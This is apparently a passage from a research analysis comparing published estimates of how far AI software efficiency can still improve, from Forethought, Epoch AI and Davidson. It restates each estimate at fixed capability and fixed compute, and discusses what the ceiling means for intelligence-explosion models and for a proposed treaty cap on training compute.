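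| Estimate | Starting system | Held fixed | What counts as software | Unit | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | GPT-6, 10²⁹ FLOP | Not stated | Everything except compute, but only gains in training efficiency | OOMs of effective compute | 9 to 15, midpoint 12 |
| Davidson and colleagues, March 2025 | Top-human-level AI, 10²⁹ FLOP | Not stated | The same | OOMs of effective compute | About 12 in the body, 13 in the summary |
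| Forethought, August 2025 | ASARA, 10²⁸ FLOP | Compute, for the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning | The same | OOMs of training efficiency, also counted as years | 6 to 16 |
| Forethought, August 2025 variant | Software some years before ASARA | The same | The same | The same | 9 to 19 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 2020 algorithms, 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI | Capability | Ideas and algorithms for training | Effective FLOP | 12, by Epoch AI's account |
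| Epoch AI, Direct Approach, 2023 | 2023 algorithms | Capability | Algorithms and model designs | OOMs | Median 5.2, mostly 2.2 to 12 |
| Epoch AI, GATE, 2025 | Algorithms at the start of 2025 | Capability in the evidence, but the model applies the gain to all compute | Algorithms within current deep learning | Effective FLOP per FLOP | 1.7 to 8, default 4 or 5 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025 | AI that fully automates AI research | Neither | Research on AI software | Gaps between human experts | "The limits of intelligence" |

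For the Direct Approach range, Epoch AI polled its own staff and turned their answers into a lognormal distribution with parameters 1.65 and 0.656, counted in OOMs. The median is e^1.65, or about 5.2, and 80% of the distribution lies between 2.2 and 12. The 12 OOMs for Davidson's 2023 report come from the appendix to GATE, where Epoch AI explains that he anchored the limit to the human brain. Cotra's 2020 forecast put 30 years of human learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP, 12 OOMs below Davidson's 10³⁶. This sets the limit at human learning, whereas Forethought expects the limit to be well beyond that.

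The rows are also not fully independent. All four Forethought figures include the same estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right. Cotra's 10²⁴ FLOP is used in those four figures, in Davidson's 2023 limit and in one of the arguments behind GATE. Davidson thinks someone could substantially improve on Forethought's estimate with a week of research and expert interviews.

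### Which direction the forecasters mean

Of the Forethought publications, only Davidson and Houlden's August paper states a direction, and only for the gains beyond human learning. The March note compares the compute for GPT-6 with the compute for a human lifetime, which holds capability fixed, and then adds the 4 to 10 OOMs. It does not say how to read them, though an upward reading is natural because Forethought introduces the exercise as a question about how large the increases in capability could be.

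The companion paper is clearer about which measure it uses. Davidson and colleagues convert the software gain into about four "GPT-sized" jumps in capability, each as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and worth 3 OOMs of effective compute. This conversion makes sense only if compute stays fixed and capability rises. It also fits a total of 12 OOMs better than the 13 given in the summary. The 13 is probably a mistake, because the body of the paper adds 5 and 7 to get 12, repeats that total in its tables, and contains nothing that adds up to 13.

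Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report describes software progress as either reducing the compute required for AGI or increasing a developer's effective compute. These descriptions are equivalent at the level of AGI, but the report's model also applies the same multiplier to much weaker systems, such as AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This assumes that scaling curves are parallel. GATE makes the same assumption, which Epoch AI lists among GATE's limitations because a single number for algorithmic progress cannot capture gains that vary with scale.

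### From 12 to 11

The midpoint of Forethought's estimates fell from 12 OOMs in March to 11 in August because the two estimates have different starting points. The March note starts from 10²⁹ FLOP and the August paper from 10²⁸. Both assume that human learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the distance to human learning falls from 5 OOMs to 4. Both also assume that the best software is 4 to 10 OOMs better than human learning, with a midpoint of 7, so the lower total does not reflect greater pessimism about the limit.

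Both starting figures were assumed rather than measured. In March, Forethought assumed that compute would increase as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In August, Davidson and Houlden chose a figure ten times lower than the one Forethought cites as Epoch AI's estimate for the biggest AI company by the end of the decade. If GPT-6 Astra, which took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, were the human-level system that the March note describes, the note's method would give 7 to 13 OOMs with a midpoint of 10, but the limit would be in the same place.

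The range widened from 9–15 OOMs in March to 6–16 OOMs in August, while the midpoint changed less. In March, Forethought used a single value of 5 OOMs for the distance to human learning, which Davidson and Houlden replaced with a range of 2–6 OOMs.

Lowering the starting compute affects the two measures differently. At fixed capability, both estimates end at the same amount of compute, and the August estimate starts closer to it. At fixed compute, a lower start also lowers the end point. With the best possible software, 7 OOMs better than human learning, a developer who has 10²⁹ FLOP can train a system that would take 10³⁶ FLOP of brain-like learning. A developer with 10²⁸ FLOP can only train a less capable system, equivalent to 10³⁵ FLOP of brain-like learning.

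The range of 9 to 19 OOMs is the August estimate counted from an earlier date. Davidson and Houlden assume AI gradually speeds up research over the five years before ASARA. Training efficiency has been improving by about half an OOM a year, which would add about 2.5 OOMs over those years, and they add 3 to include some of the speed-up. With this range, and a higher starting value for the returns to research, the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rises from 17% to 32%.

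Forethought's August paper is not entirely consistent about how far current software is from the limit. To estimate how much the returns to research, *r*, will fall before ASARA, Davidson and Houlden assume a distance of about 10 OOMs. They therefore reduce *r* from 1.7 by 0.17 per OOM, which brings it to about 1.2 after 3 OOMs of progress. But their own variant puts the distance at 14 OOMs, which would reduce *r* by only 0.12 per OOM and leave it at about 1.3 when ASARA arrives. In their median simulation, progress would then accelerate for nearly 3 OOMs instead of nearly 2.

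### Why GATE's ceiling is so much lower

GATE's default is 10⁴ in its parameter table and 10⁵ in the explanation below. Epoch AI calls the number highly speculative and offers three arguments that lead to very different values.

ViT-Huge/14, an image classifier that gets 89% of ImageNet right, took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Bubeck and Sellke showed that a smooth function needs at least *n* × *d* parameters to fit *n* points of *d*-dimensional data, and Epoch AI uses this result to estimate the least compute that could match the classifier's accuracy. It sets *n* to 1,000, the number of ImageNet classes, and *d* to 40, which gives 40,000 parameters. It allows 400 pieces of data per class, or 400,000 in total. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per piece of data, so the minimum is about 10¹¹ FLOP, around 10 OOMs less than ViT-Huge/14 used.

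That saving is probably far too large. The theorem uses the number of training examples, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so entering 1,000 assumes that each class is learned from a single picture. Entering 1.3 million in both places in the formula gives 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and reduces the saving to 4.4 OOMs. This estimate still covers only one test of image recognition, which may have little to do with the room for improvement in AI research.

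The next argument, Davidson's comparison with the brain, gives 12 OOMs. The last argument is that algorithms have improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or roughly 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks there is a better than even chance of another 4. If so, the median limit must be more than 4 OOMs away, and 10⁵ is the more sensible of the two defaults.

The top of GATE's range is 8 OOMs, below the results of the first two arguments. Epoch AI does not explain why the range stops there, but it defines the ceiling as the best efficiency possible within the current deep learning paradigm. Davidson and Houlden allow for learning algorithms unlike any in use, so some of the disagreement is about what the ceiling covers.

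The models also differ in what they count as software. GATE leaves out data and uses a separate parameter for the benefit of letting a model think for longer. At the default settings, that parameter can make a system perform as though it had been trained with about 300 times more compute (2.5 OOMs). The Direct Approach counts less precise number formats and better use of memory as hardware specialisation, which Epoch AI caps at a factor of 250 in total. Davidson and Houlden's definition of software includes data and inference techniques, so their limit should be somewhat higher than the other two even if everyone agreed about algorithms.

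A ceiling of 5 OOMs slows progress earlier and much more in GATE than in the Direct Approach. In GATE, growth declines steadily from the start, and with one of the five OOMs left it is a fifth of what it would be without a ceiling. In the Direct Approach, progress one OOM below the ceiling is still about 95% as fast as it would otherwise be.

### Counting from the same software

To compare the estimates, we count them all from the software that will train ASARA with 10²⁸ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden's allowance of 3 OOMs covers progress from 2025 to ASARA. At half an OOM a year, starting from 2023 instead adds 1 OOM, and starting from 2020 adds 2.5. The system in the March note needs ten times as much compute as ASARA, so its software is 1 OOM behind.

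| Estimate | From its own start | Progress before ASARA | Left at ASARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | 9 to 15 (midpoint 12) | 1 | 8 to 14 (11) |
| Forethought, August 2025 | 6 to 16 (midpoint 11) | 0 | 6 to 16 (11) |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 12 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | 2.2 to 12 (median 5.2) | 4 | 0 to 8 (1.2) |
| Epoch AI, GATE | 1.7 to 8 (default 4 or 5) | 3 | 0 to 5 (1 or 2) |

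Aligning the starting points brings the two Forethought estimates together and pushes Epoch AI's further away. A zero means that software reaches its ceiling before ASARA, so developers would need more than 10²⁸ FLOP to train it. With GATE's default, software has only 1 or 2 OOMs of improvement left when ASARA arrives, so even the best possible software would need 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train ASARA, 100 to 1,000 times as much as a human lifetime of learning. GATE's default therefore conflicts with the view that developers will eventually match the brain's learning efficiency, at least if ASARA starts out as inefficient as Davidson and Houlden assume.

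The 6.5 OOMs from Davidson's 2023 report should equal the distance from ASARA to human learning, which he and Houlden later put at 4. The 2.5 OOM difference reflects a lower estimate of how much compute human-level AI requires. With 2020 algorithms, the later ASARA would take about 10³³·⁵ FLOP, roughly 300 times less than the 10³⁶ he had assumed for AGI. Part of that gap may be because ASARA only has to automate AI research, while AGI has to do nearly every cognitive task. He had also run his 2023 model with a median of 10³¹ FLOP, which some people thought more likely. With that median, human learning would be 7 OOMs from 2020 software and only 1.5 from ASARA's.

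These restated figures depend on how fast software is improving, which is the subject of most of the newer research. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is twice as fast in OOMs as the rate in the table. Five years of progress before ASARA would use up 5 OOMs instead of 3. GATE counts forward from 2025, so its default would leave no OOMs at ASARA. Forethought counts from ASARA, so its estimate for the software of five years earlier would rise from 9–19 OOMs to 11–21. A faster rate is evidence about the limit only if it changes someone's view of what the best software could do.

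### Orders of magnitude that are not limits

According to Forethought, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude (OOM) of algorithmic progress. They were describing how long the explosion would last, and it can end long before software stops improving. The 10-OOM gap between their figure and a midpoint of 11 therefore does not show that they disagree about the limit.

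The August simulation shows that the two claims need not conflict much. In it, *r* falls linearly to zero at the limit, so progress accelerates over the first 1 − 1/*r* of the distance, where *r* is the starting value. With the median of 1.2 and a limit 11 OOMs away, the acceleration lasts for 1.8 OOMs. It would last for exactly one OOM if *r* started at 1.1, and for almost 8 at Davidson and Houlden's upper value of 3.6. So Erdil and Barnett could accept Forethought's entire estimate of the limit and disagree only about how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought expects the explosion to last for at least several OOMs, but fast progress can continue for some time after it stops accelerating.

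Davidson and colleagues describe such a scenario, in which a software intelligence explosion slows after about 3 OOMs. Progress speeds up again later, when AI also automates chip design and production. They still estimate the software limit at 12 OOMs.

The "effective FLOP gap" in Davidson's 2023 report is the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. His best guess is 4 OOMs, with a range of 1 to 8. This figure is easy to misread in the same way because it looks very like GATE's ceiling. However, developers can cross the gap with better chips or more money as well as better software, and the Open Philanthropy model combines all three.

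Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, applies to chips. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to produce one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Present chips manage about 10¹³, so their energy efficiency could improve by about 6.5 OOMs, of which about 2 are available with current chip technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

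These figures are OOMs of hardware efficiency (calculations per joule), not software efficiency (learning per calculation). A software intelligence explosion uses the chips a company already has, so these OOMs would not contribute to it. GATE caps hardware separately, at 5 OOMs more calculations per dollar than at present.

Forethought, however, adds 12 OOMs from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from building more chips with energy captured on Earth, for a total of 23. Whether the software and chip technology gains can be added depends on the measure. At fixed capability, 12 OOMs fewer FLOP and 6 OOMs more FLOP per joule would mean 18 OOMs less energy, if software could save that much. At fixed compute, adding them assumes that the best software has the same advantage when the company has a million times more compute. In the earlier invented example, where the best software's curve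 was twice as steep, raising the budget from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP increased the software headroom from 6 to 8 OOMs. The total gain over the original system was therefore 10 OOMs, not the 8 obtained by adding the 2 OOMs of extra compute to the original 6.

### Restated at fixed capability

Forethought's range of 6 to 16 OOMs shrinks to about 5 to 7.6 when restated as a measure of how little compute ASARA could need. The bottom falls from 6 to 5 because human variation and better coordination mainly raise capability, so they have to be removed from the sum. The top is limited by the minimum compute needed for learning. If that minimum is one month's experience, as assumed earlier, the headroom cannot exceed 7.6 OOMs, which rules out the original midpoint of 11. The month is an invented figure, but even if a single day were enough, the top would be only 9.1 OOMs.

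Davidson's 2023 limit needs less adjustment because he already held capability fixed. If the best software is exactly as efficient as human learning, ASARA's training compute can fall from 10²⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a reduction of 4 OOMs. GATE's default stays at 1 or 2 OOMs, and its upper value of 8 is still restated as 5. None of these figures is near the floor, so the floor doesn't change them.

On this measure, the estimates are much closer together than the published figures. The highest is about 7.6 OOMs instead of 16, and the bottom of Forethought's range equals the top of GATE's, at 5 OOMs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether developers can match the brain's efficiency and then improve on it by a few OOMs.

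### Restated at fixed compute

Forethought's 6 to 16 OOMs can be used unchanged as a fixed-compute estimate if the scaling curves are parallel. The 4 to 10 OOMs are already labelled as fixed-compute, so only the distance from ASARA to human learning needs converting. The other estimates need converting in full, and none of the forecasters gives the slopes of the scaling curves.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives an idea of the possible effect. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the gain from that switch is about 1.3 times as large in OOMs when measured at fixed compute as at fixed capability. The table applies the same ratio to the estimates counted from ASARA. Nobody knows whether a similar ratio would hold for the gain from ASARA's software to the best possible software, and improvements such as data filtering push the ratio the other way.

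| Estimate, counted from ASARA | Fixed capability | Fixed compute, parallel curves | Fixed compute, ratio of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GATE default | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, GATE upper value | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Limit equal to human learning | 4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 midpoint | At most 7.6 | 11 | About 12 |

In the last row, the ratio applies only to the 4 OOMs between ASARA and human learning. The other 7 are unchanged, which assumes that Davidson and Houlden already expressed them in terms of ASARA's software.

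Even a ratio of 2 would raise GATE's default to no more than 4 OOMs, so a difference in slope cannot explain most of the gap between Epoch AI and Forethought. At fixed compute, they disagree mainly about the seven factors. GATE has no counterpart to an undertrained brain or to far better lessons, which together account for up to 7.5 of Forethought's OOMs.

The simulation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* ends at "the limits of intelligence", which can't be converted because it isn't an amount of compute. Its milestones are easier to convert. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher at a company is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. In a footnote to the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's exchange rate to place such a system about 6 OOMs above ASARA, and they guess that superintelligence in every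 field would take another 4. If AI could get that far on a fixed set of chips, the fixed-compute headroom would have to be at least 10 OOMs, which is compatible with Forethought's range but not with GATE's. In some runs of the AI Futures simulation, though, the explosion dies down before AI becomes superintelligent, and getting there takes more compute.

Epoch AI's ImageNet argument also can't be usefully restated at fixed compute. ViT-Huge/14 already classifies 89% of the images correctly, so the best software could add at most 11 percentage points with the same 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. As with AlexNet, the original design might not reach the improved score with any amount of compute, so the gain has no clear value in OOMs.

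## Which questions each measure answers

People who ask how much software efficiency remains usually have a more specific question in mind. A forecaster may want to know how capable AI could become on existing chips, while a government may want to know whether a small company could ever train a dangerous model. The first question holds hardware fixed and the second holds capability fixed, so they need different measures.

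| Question | Measure | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How capable could AI become on the chips a company already has? | Fixed-compute headroom | The company's training budget |
| How cheaply could others train a human-level system? | Fixed-capability headroom | Human level |
| Would a cap on training compute hold? | Fixed-capability headroom | The weakest system the cap is meant to prevent |
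| How many copies of a given system could run? | Fixed-capability headroom in runtime compute | That system's capability |

The question in the top row applies to a software intelligence explosion, because the company keeps all its chips running and looks for the best system it can train with them.

The cost of imitating ASARA depends on fixed-capability headroom. Magic's larger training run, of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, cost about $4 million. At that price, training ASARA with 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $25 billion, and 4 OOMs of fixed-capability headroom would reduce that to $2.5 million. Someone who instead used Davidson and Houlden's median of 11 OOMs, most of which they estimated at fixed compute, would conclude that training ASARA could one day cost 25 cents.

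Some questions need both measures, such as how far ahead a leading company stays. That depends on how cheap its current model becomes for others and how much the company can improve in the meantime. These two changes correspond to the access and performance effects described by Pilz and colleagues, who point out that even a small lead can be decisive where only relative performance counts, as in algorithmic trading. They add that a large developer might defend against weaker hostile models by running more or faster copies of its own model, which makes runtime compute relevant too.

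### Training gains and runtime gains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute. Training savings and inference savings are both measured at fixed capability, but they can differ greatly in size.

Forethought explains the difference with the scaling rule from the Chinchilla paper. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data, but runtime compute per token depends only on the parameters. Suppose a better design lets a model with half as many parameters do the same work. By the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model also needs half as much data, so training compute falls by a factor of 4 but runtime compute by only a factor of 2.

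Other improvements raise training and runtime efficiency equally. Ant Group's mixture-of-experts model, for example, was roughly seven times as efficient in both training and use. Davidson and Houlden conclude that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency.

That range describes typical improvements, but some fall outside it. Better training data could let a model of the same size learn from a quarter as much data, which would cut training compute by a factor of four without changing the compute needed to run the model. Fixing an undertrained model saves more at runtime than in training. In the earlier calculation for the brain, the model that reached the same error with the least training compute needed 40,000 times less of it, but had 280,000 times fewer connections and so saved even more at runtime.

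Under the typical range, 4 OOMs of training gains bring 2 to 4 OOMs of runtime gains. A company that could initially run a million human-equivalents could then run between 100 million and 10 billion. A forecaster who has only a training figure is therefore uncertain about the number of copies by a factor of 100, even before considering how little compute a human-level system could run on.

Runtime gains can also arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that more efficient inference cuts costs immediately, whereas a better training method brings no benefit until the next training run.

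Regulators who want to limit both training and runtime compute need estimates of both kinds of headroom. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. If each human-equivalent needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the runtime limit allows 100,000 of them. If runtime efficiency improved 100-fold, the same limit would allow 10 million.

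### One variable for all software

Many forecasts combine these quantities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies training compute, training efficiency and the inference compute for running copies into a single figure for AI research effort, so a thousandfold gain in training efficiency counts as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. In its scenario for the next decade, the three factors grow 10,000-fold, 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, so research effort grows 10¹¹-fold.

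Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion represents software with one variable and gives it one ceiling, where the returns to research, *r*, reach zero. The estimate of *r* comes largely from data at fixed capability, but most of the ceiling is estimated at fixed compute.

Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image classifiers, which they double to 2.8 to count gains in capability. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining, then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing.

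Davidson and Houlden's next adjustment depends on the choice of measure. Past researchers could look for algorithms that worked only on newly available amounts of hardware, which would be impossible in a simulation with fixed compute. To correct for this, Davidson and Houlden replace Epoch AI's 9-month halving time with the 16-month halving time from OpenAI's AlexNet record. They multiply 3 by 9/16 and get 1.7. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the AlexNet record doesn't really hold hardware fixed, because matching AlexNet takes less hardware every year, and that progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster.

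With about 10 OOMs remaining, *r* falls by 0.17 per OOM and is still about 1.2 when ASARA arrives, so progress accelerates. If only 5 OOMs remained, *r* would fall by 0.34 per OOM and be about 0.7 by then, so progress would slow down from the start of the simulation. The evidence about past research is the same in both cases.

Whether fixed-capability returns can be combined with a fixed-compute ceiling depends on why the two headrooms differ. Suppose the scaling curves are parallel, and fixed-capability headroom is smaller only because learning takes some minimum amount of compute. Until software gets close to that minimum, each OOM saved at fixed capability is also an OOM gained at fixed compute. It is then correct to combine returns of 1.7 with a ceiling of 10 OOMs, and using 5 OOMs would make progress slow down too early. Davidson and Houlden give this kind of reason, using the example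 of the GPT-4 forward pass, for expecting less headroom at fixed capability.

The combination does cause an error if the curves have different slopes. Suppose that every OOM saved at fixed capability comes with 2 OOMs of gain at fixed compute, both in the past and in the future.

| Returns measured at | Ceiling measured at | Starting *r* | OOMs to ceiling | Fall in *r* per OOM | *r* reaches 1 after |
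|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | Fixed capability | 1.7 | 5 | 0.34 | 2.1 OOMs |
| Fixed capability | Fixed compute | 1.7 | 10 | 0.17 | 4.1 OOMs |
| Fixed compute | Fixed compute | 3.4 | 10 | 0.34 | 7.1 OOMs |

The bottom row is correct for a company whose compute stays constant. The mixed row has the correct ceiling but shows the acceleration ending 3 OOMs too soon. If better software gave smaller gains at fixed compute than at fixed capability, the mixed row would show the acceleration ending too late instead.

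A measure that counts only runtime efficiency needs its own ceiling. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimate *r*, the returns to research, when the only benefit is that each copy of an AI takes less compute to run. They cut their original estimate of 1.4 to about 1, because runtime gains can be smaller than training gains. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and storing numbers less precisely. They conclude that this narrower progress could well accelerate too, but they give no ceiling for it. If 3 OOMs of runtime efficiency remained, an *r* of 1.5 would drop below 1 after one OOM. With the 11 OOMs in the main simulation, it would stay above 1 for 3.7 OOMs.

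### When one variable is enough

A reader of Forethought's paper objected that the term "software" covers too much. The reader wanted to separate efficiency from quality, and perhaps also training efficiency from runtime efficiency and faster copies from more copies. The reader also pointed out that an insight from today's systems may not hold after a tenfold or hundredfold change in scale.

Davidson defends the model's simplicity on the grounds that its core is four lines of code, so readers can see how each assumption affects the result and substitute their own. Splitting software into several variables would require separate returns and a separate ceiling for each, and there is almost no data for that. Ho and colleagues estimated progress both at fixed capability and at fixed compute, but couldn't test whether progress depended on scale, because too few of their starting models differed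 by several orders of magnitude of compute.

Davidson and Houlden also tested a case in which a company splits its software efficiency gains between training better models and finishing training runs sooner, because runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up. In this variant, the length of a training run halves each time the pace of software progress doubles. The chance of compressing ten years of progress into one is 19%, compared with 17% without this assumption.

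The ceiling matters little for moderate forecasts. Another reader experimented with the simulation and found that the ceiling lowers the chance of three years of progress in one year by only 5–10%. But removing the ceiling raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 20% to about 60%. One variable is therefore enough to ask whether progress would speed up substantially for a year, but the largest forecasts depend on measuring the ceiling in the right direction.

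They also depend on the assumption that returns fall in equal steps, which Davidson and Houlden say could easily be wrong in either direction. If *r* starts at 4 and the limit is 15 OOMs away, progress in the simulation accelerates for more than 11 OOMs. Davidson thinks there is a good chance that *r* would fall below 1 after only a few OOMs.

### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would have no oversight. The cap is well below current practice, since GPT-6 Astra took nearly 1,000 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably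 predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

The treaty is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, so ASARA is a suitable test. The cap can do this only if no software could train ASARA with 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden happen to use the same figure for a human lifetime of learning.

| Estimate of the limit | Least compute that could train ASARA (FLOP) | Could a cap of 10²⁴ hold indefinitely? |
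|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GATE default | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Yes |
| Equal to human learning | 10²⁴ | Only just fails |
| Forethought, restated at fixed capability | 10²⁰·⁴ to 10²³ | No |

Measuring fixed-compute headroom at a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP could answer the same question by showing whether the best system within that cap would be as capable as ASARA. Forethought's published figure starts from 10²⁸ FLOP, so it describes what a developer could do with 10,000 times the permitted compute.

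A cap that eventually fails could still be useful for years. Under Davidson and Houlden's allowance of 3 OOMs for progress before ASARA, training ASARA with 2025 software would take 10³¹ FLOP, which is 7 OOMs more than the cap. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Closing this gap would take about 15 years at the slowest rate and about 4 years at the fastest.

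Falling compute requirements also make violations harder to detect. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At full speed, those chips take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but a week to perform 10²². If training ASARA required only 10²² FLOP, anyone with 16 chips could do it in secret. Barnett expects compute-based controls to become unworkable eventually if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough.

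For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, though they think such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the yearly trend, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The treaty's technical body could lower the cap at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

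Existing models are a further complication. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many developers had released theirs openly. The treaty would ban further training of such models above 10²³ FLOP. Developers could also distil existing models into smaller ones, so *Keep the Future Human* would add the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total.

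Once someone has trained a dangerous model, the relevant measure is runtime headroom. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Governments would have to monitor small clusters too, and could never be sure that every copy had been deleted.

### Scale dependence and the cap

The case for restricting research relies on the estimate that compute requirements fall threefold a year. Forethought argues that this estimate is too high if most past gains grew with scale, because some of the apparent progress then came from the growth of training runs, which a cap would stop. In that case, the cap would stay effective for longer than the trend suggests, and restrictions on research would be less necessary.

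The two doubling times from the LSTM comparison illustrate how large the difference could be. Closing a gap of 7 OOMs would take about 14 years at the 7-month rate for growing compute, and about 25 years at the 13-month rate for compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the slower rate comes from a budget a million times smaller than the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers working at the cap can already use almost the full advantage of the Transformer, and would miss only the extra gains that appear in larger runs.

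Forethought adds that the evidence is mostly about pretraining loss, so the argument is less certain for reinforcement learning. The argument also doesn't cover gains from better data. Filtering data helps most when compute is scarce, so a developer under a compute cap would keep that benefit.

A cap on training runs would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Nine needed negligible compute because they were just faster ways to do the same mathematics. The study counts only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing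 at scale. But researchers facing a cap could also use their compute more carefully.

Barnett also found that the compute used to develop innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and projected that innovations needing significant compute would use a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A cap of that size might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research, especially if the best remaining algorithms show their advantage only in large experiments.

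Scale dependence has the opposite implication for policies that let compute grow. Forethought discusses a proposal called AI 2040, which would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. With that much compute, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so researchers would almost certainly notice its advantage. Larger training runs would also make other scale-dependent algorithms easier to discover, making it harder for governments to slow software progress.
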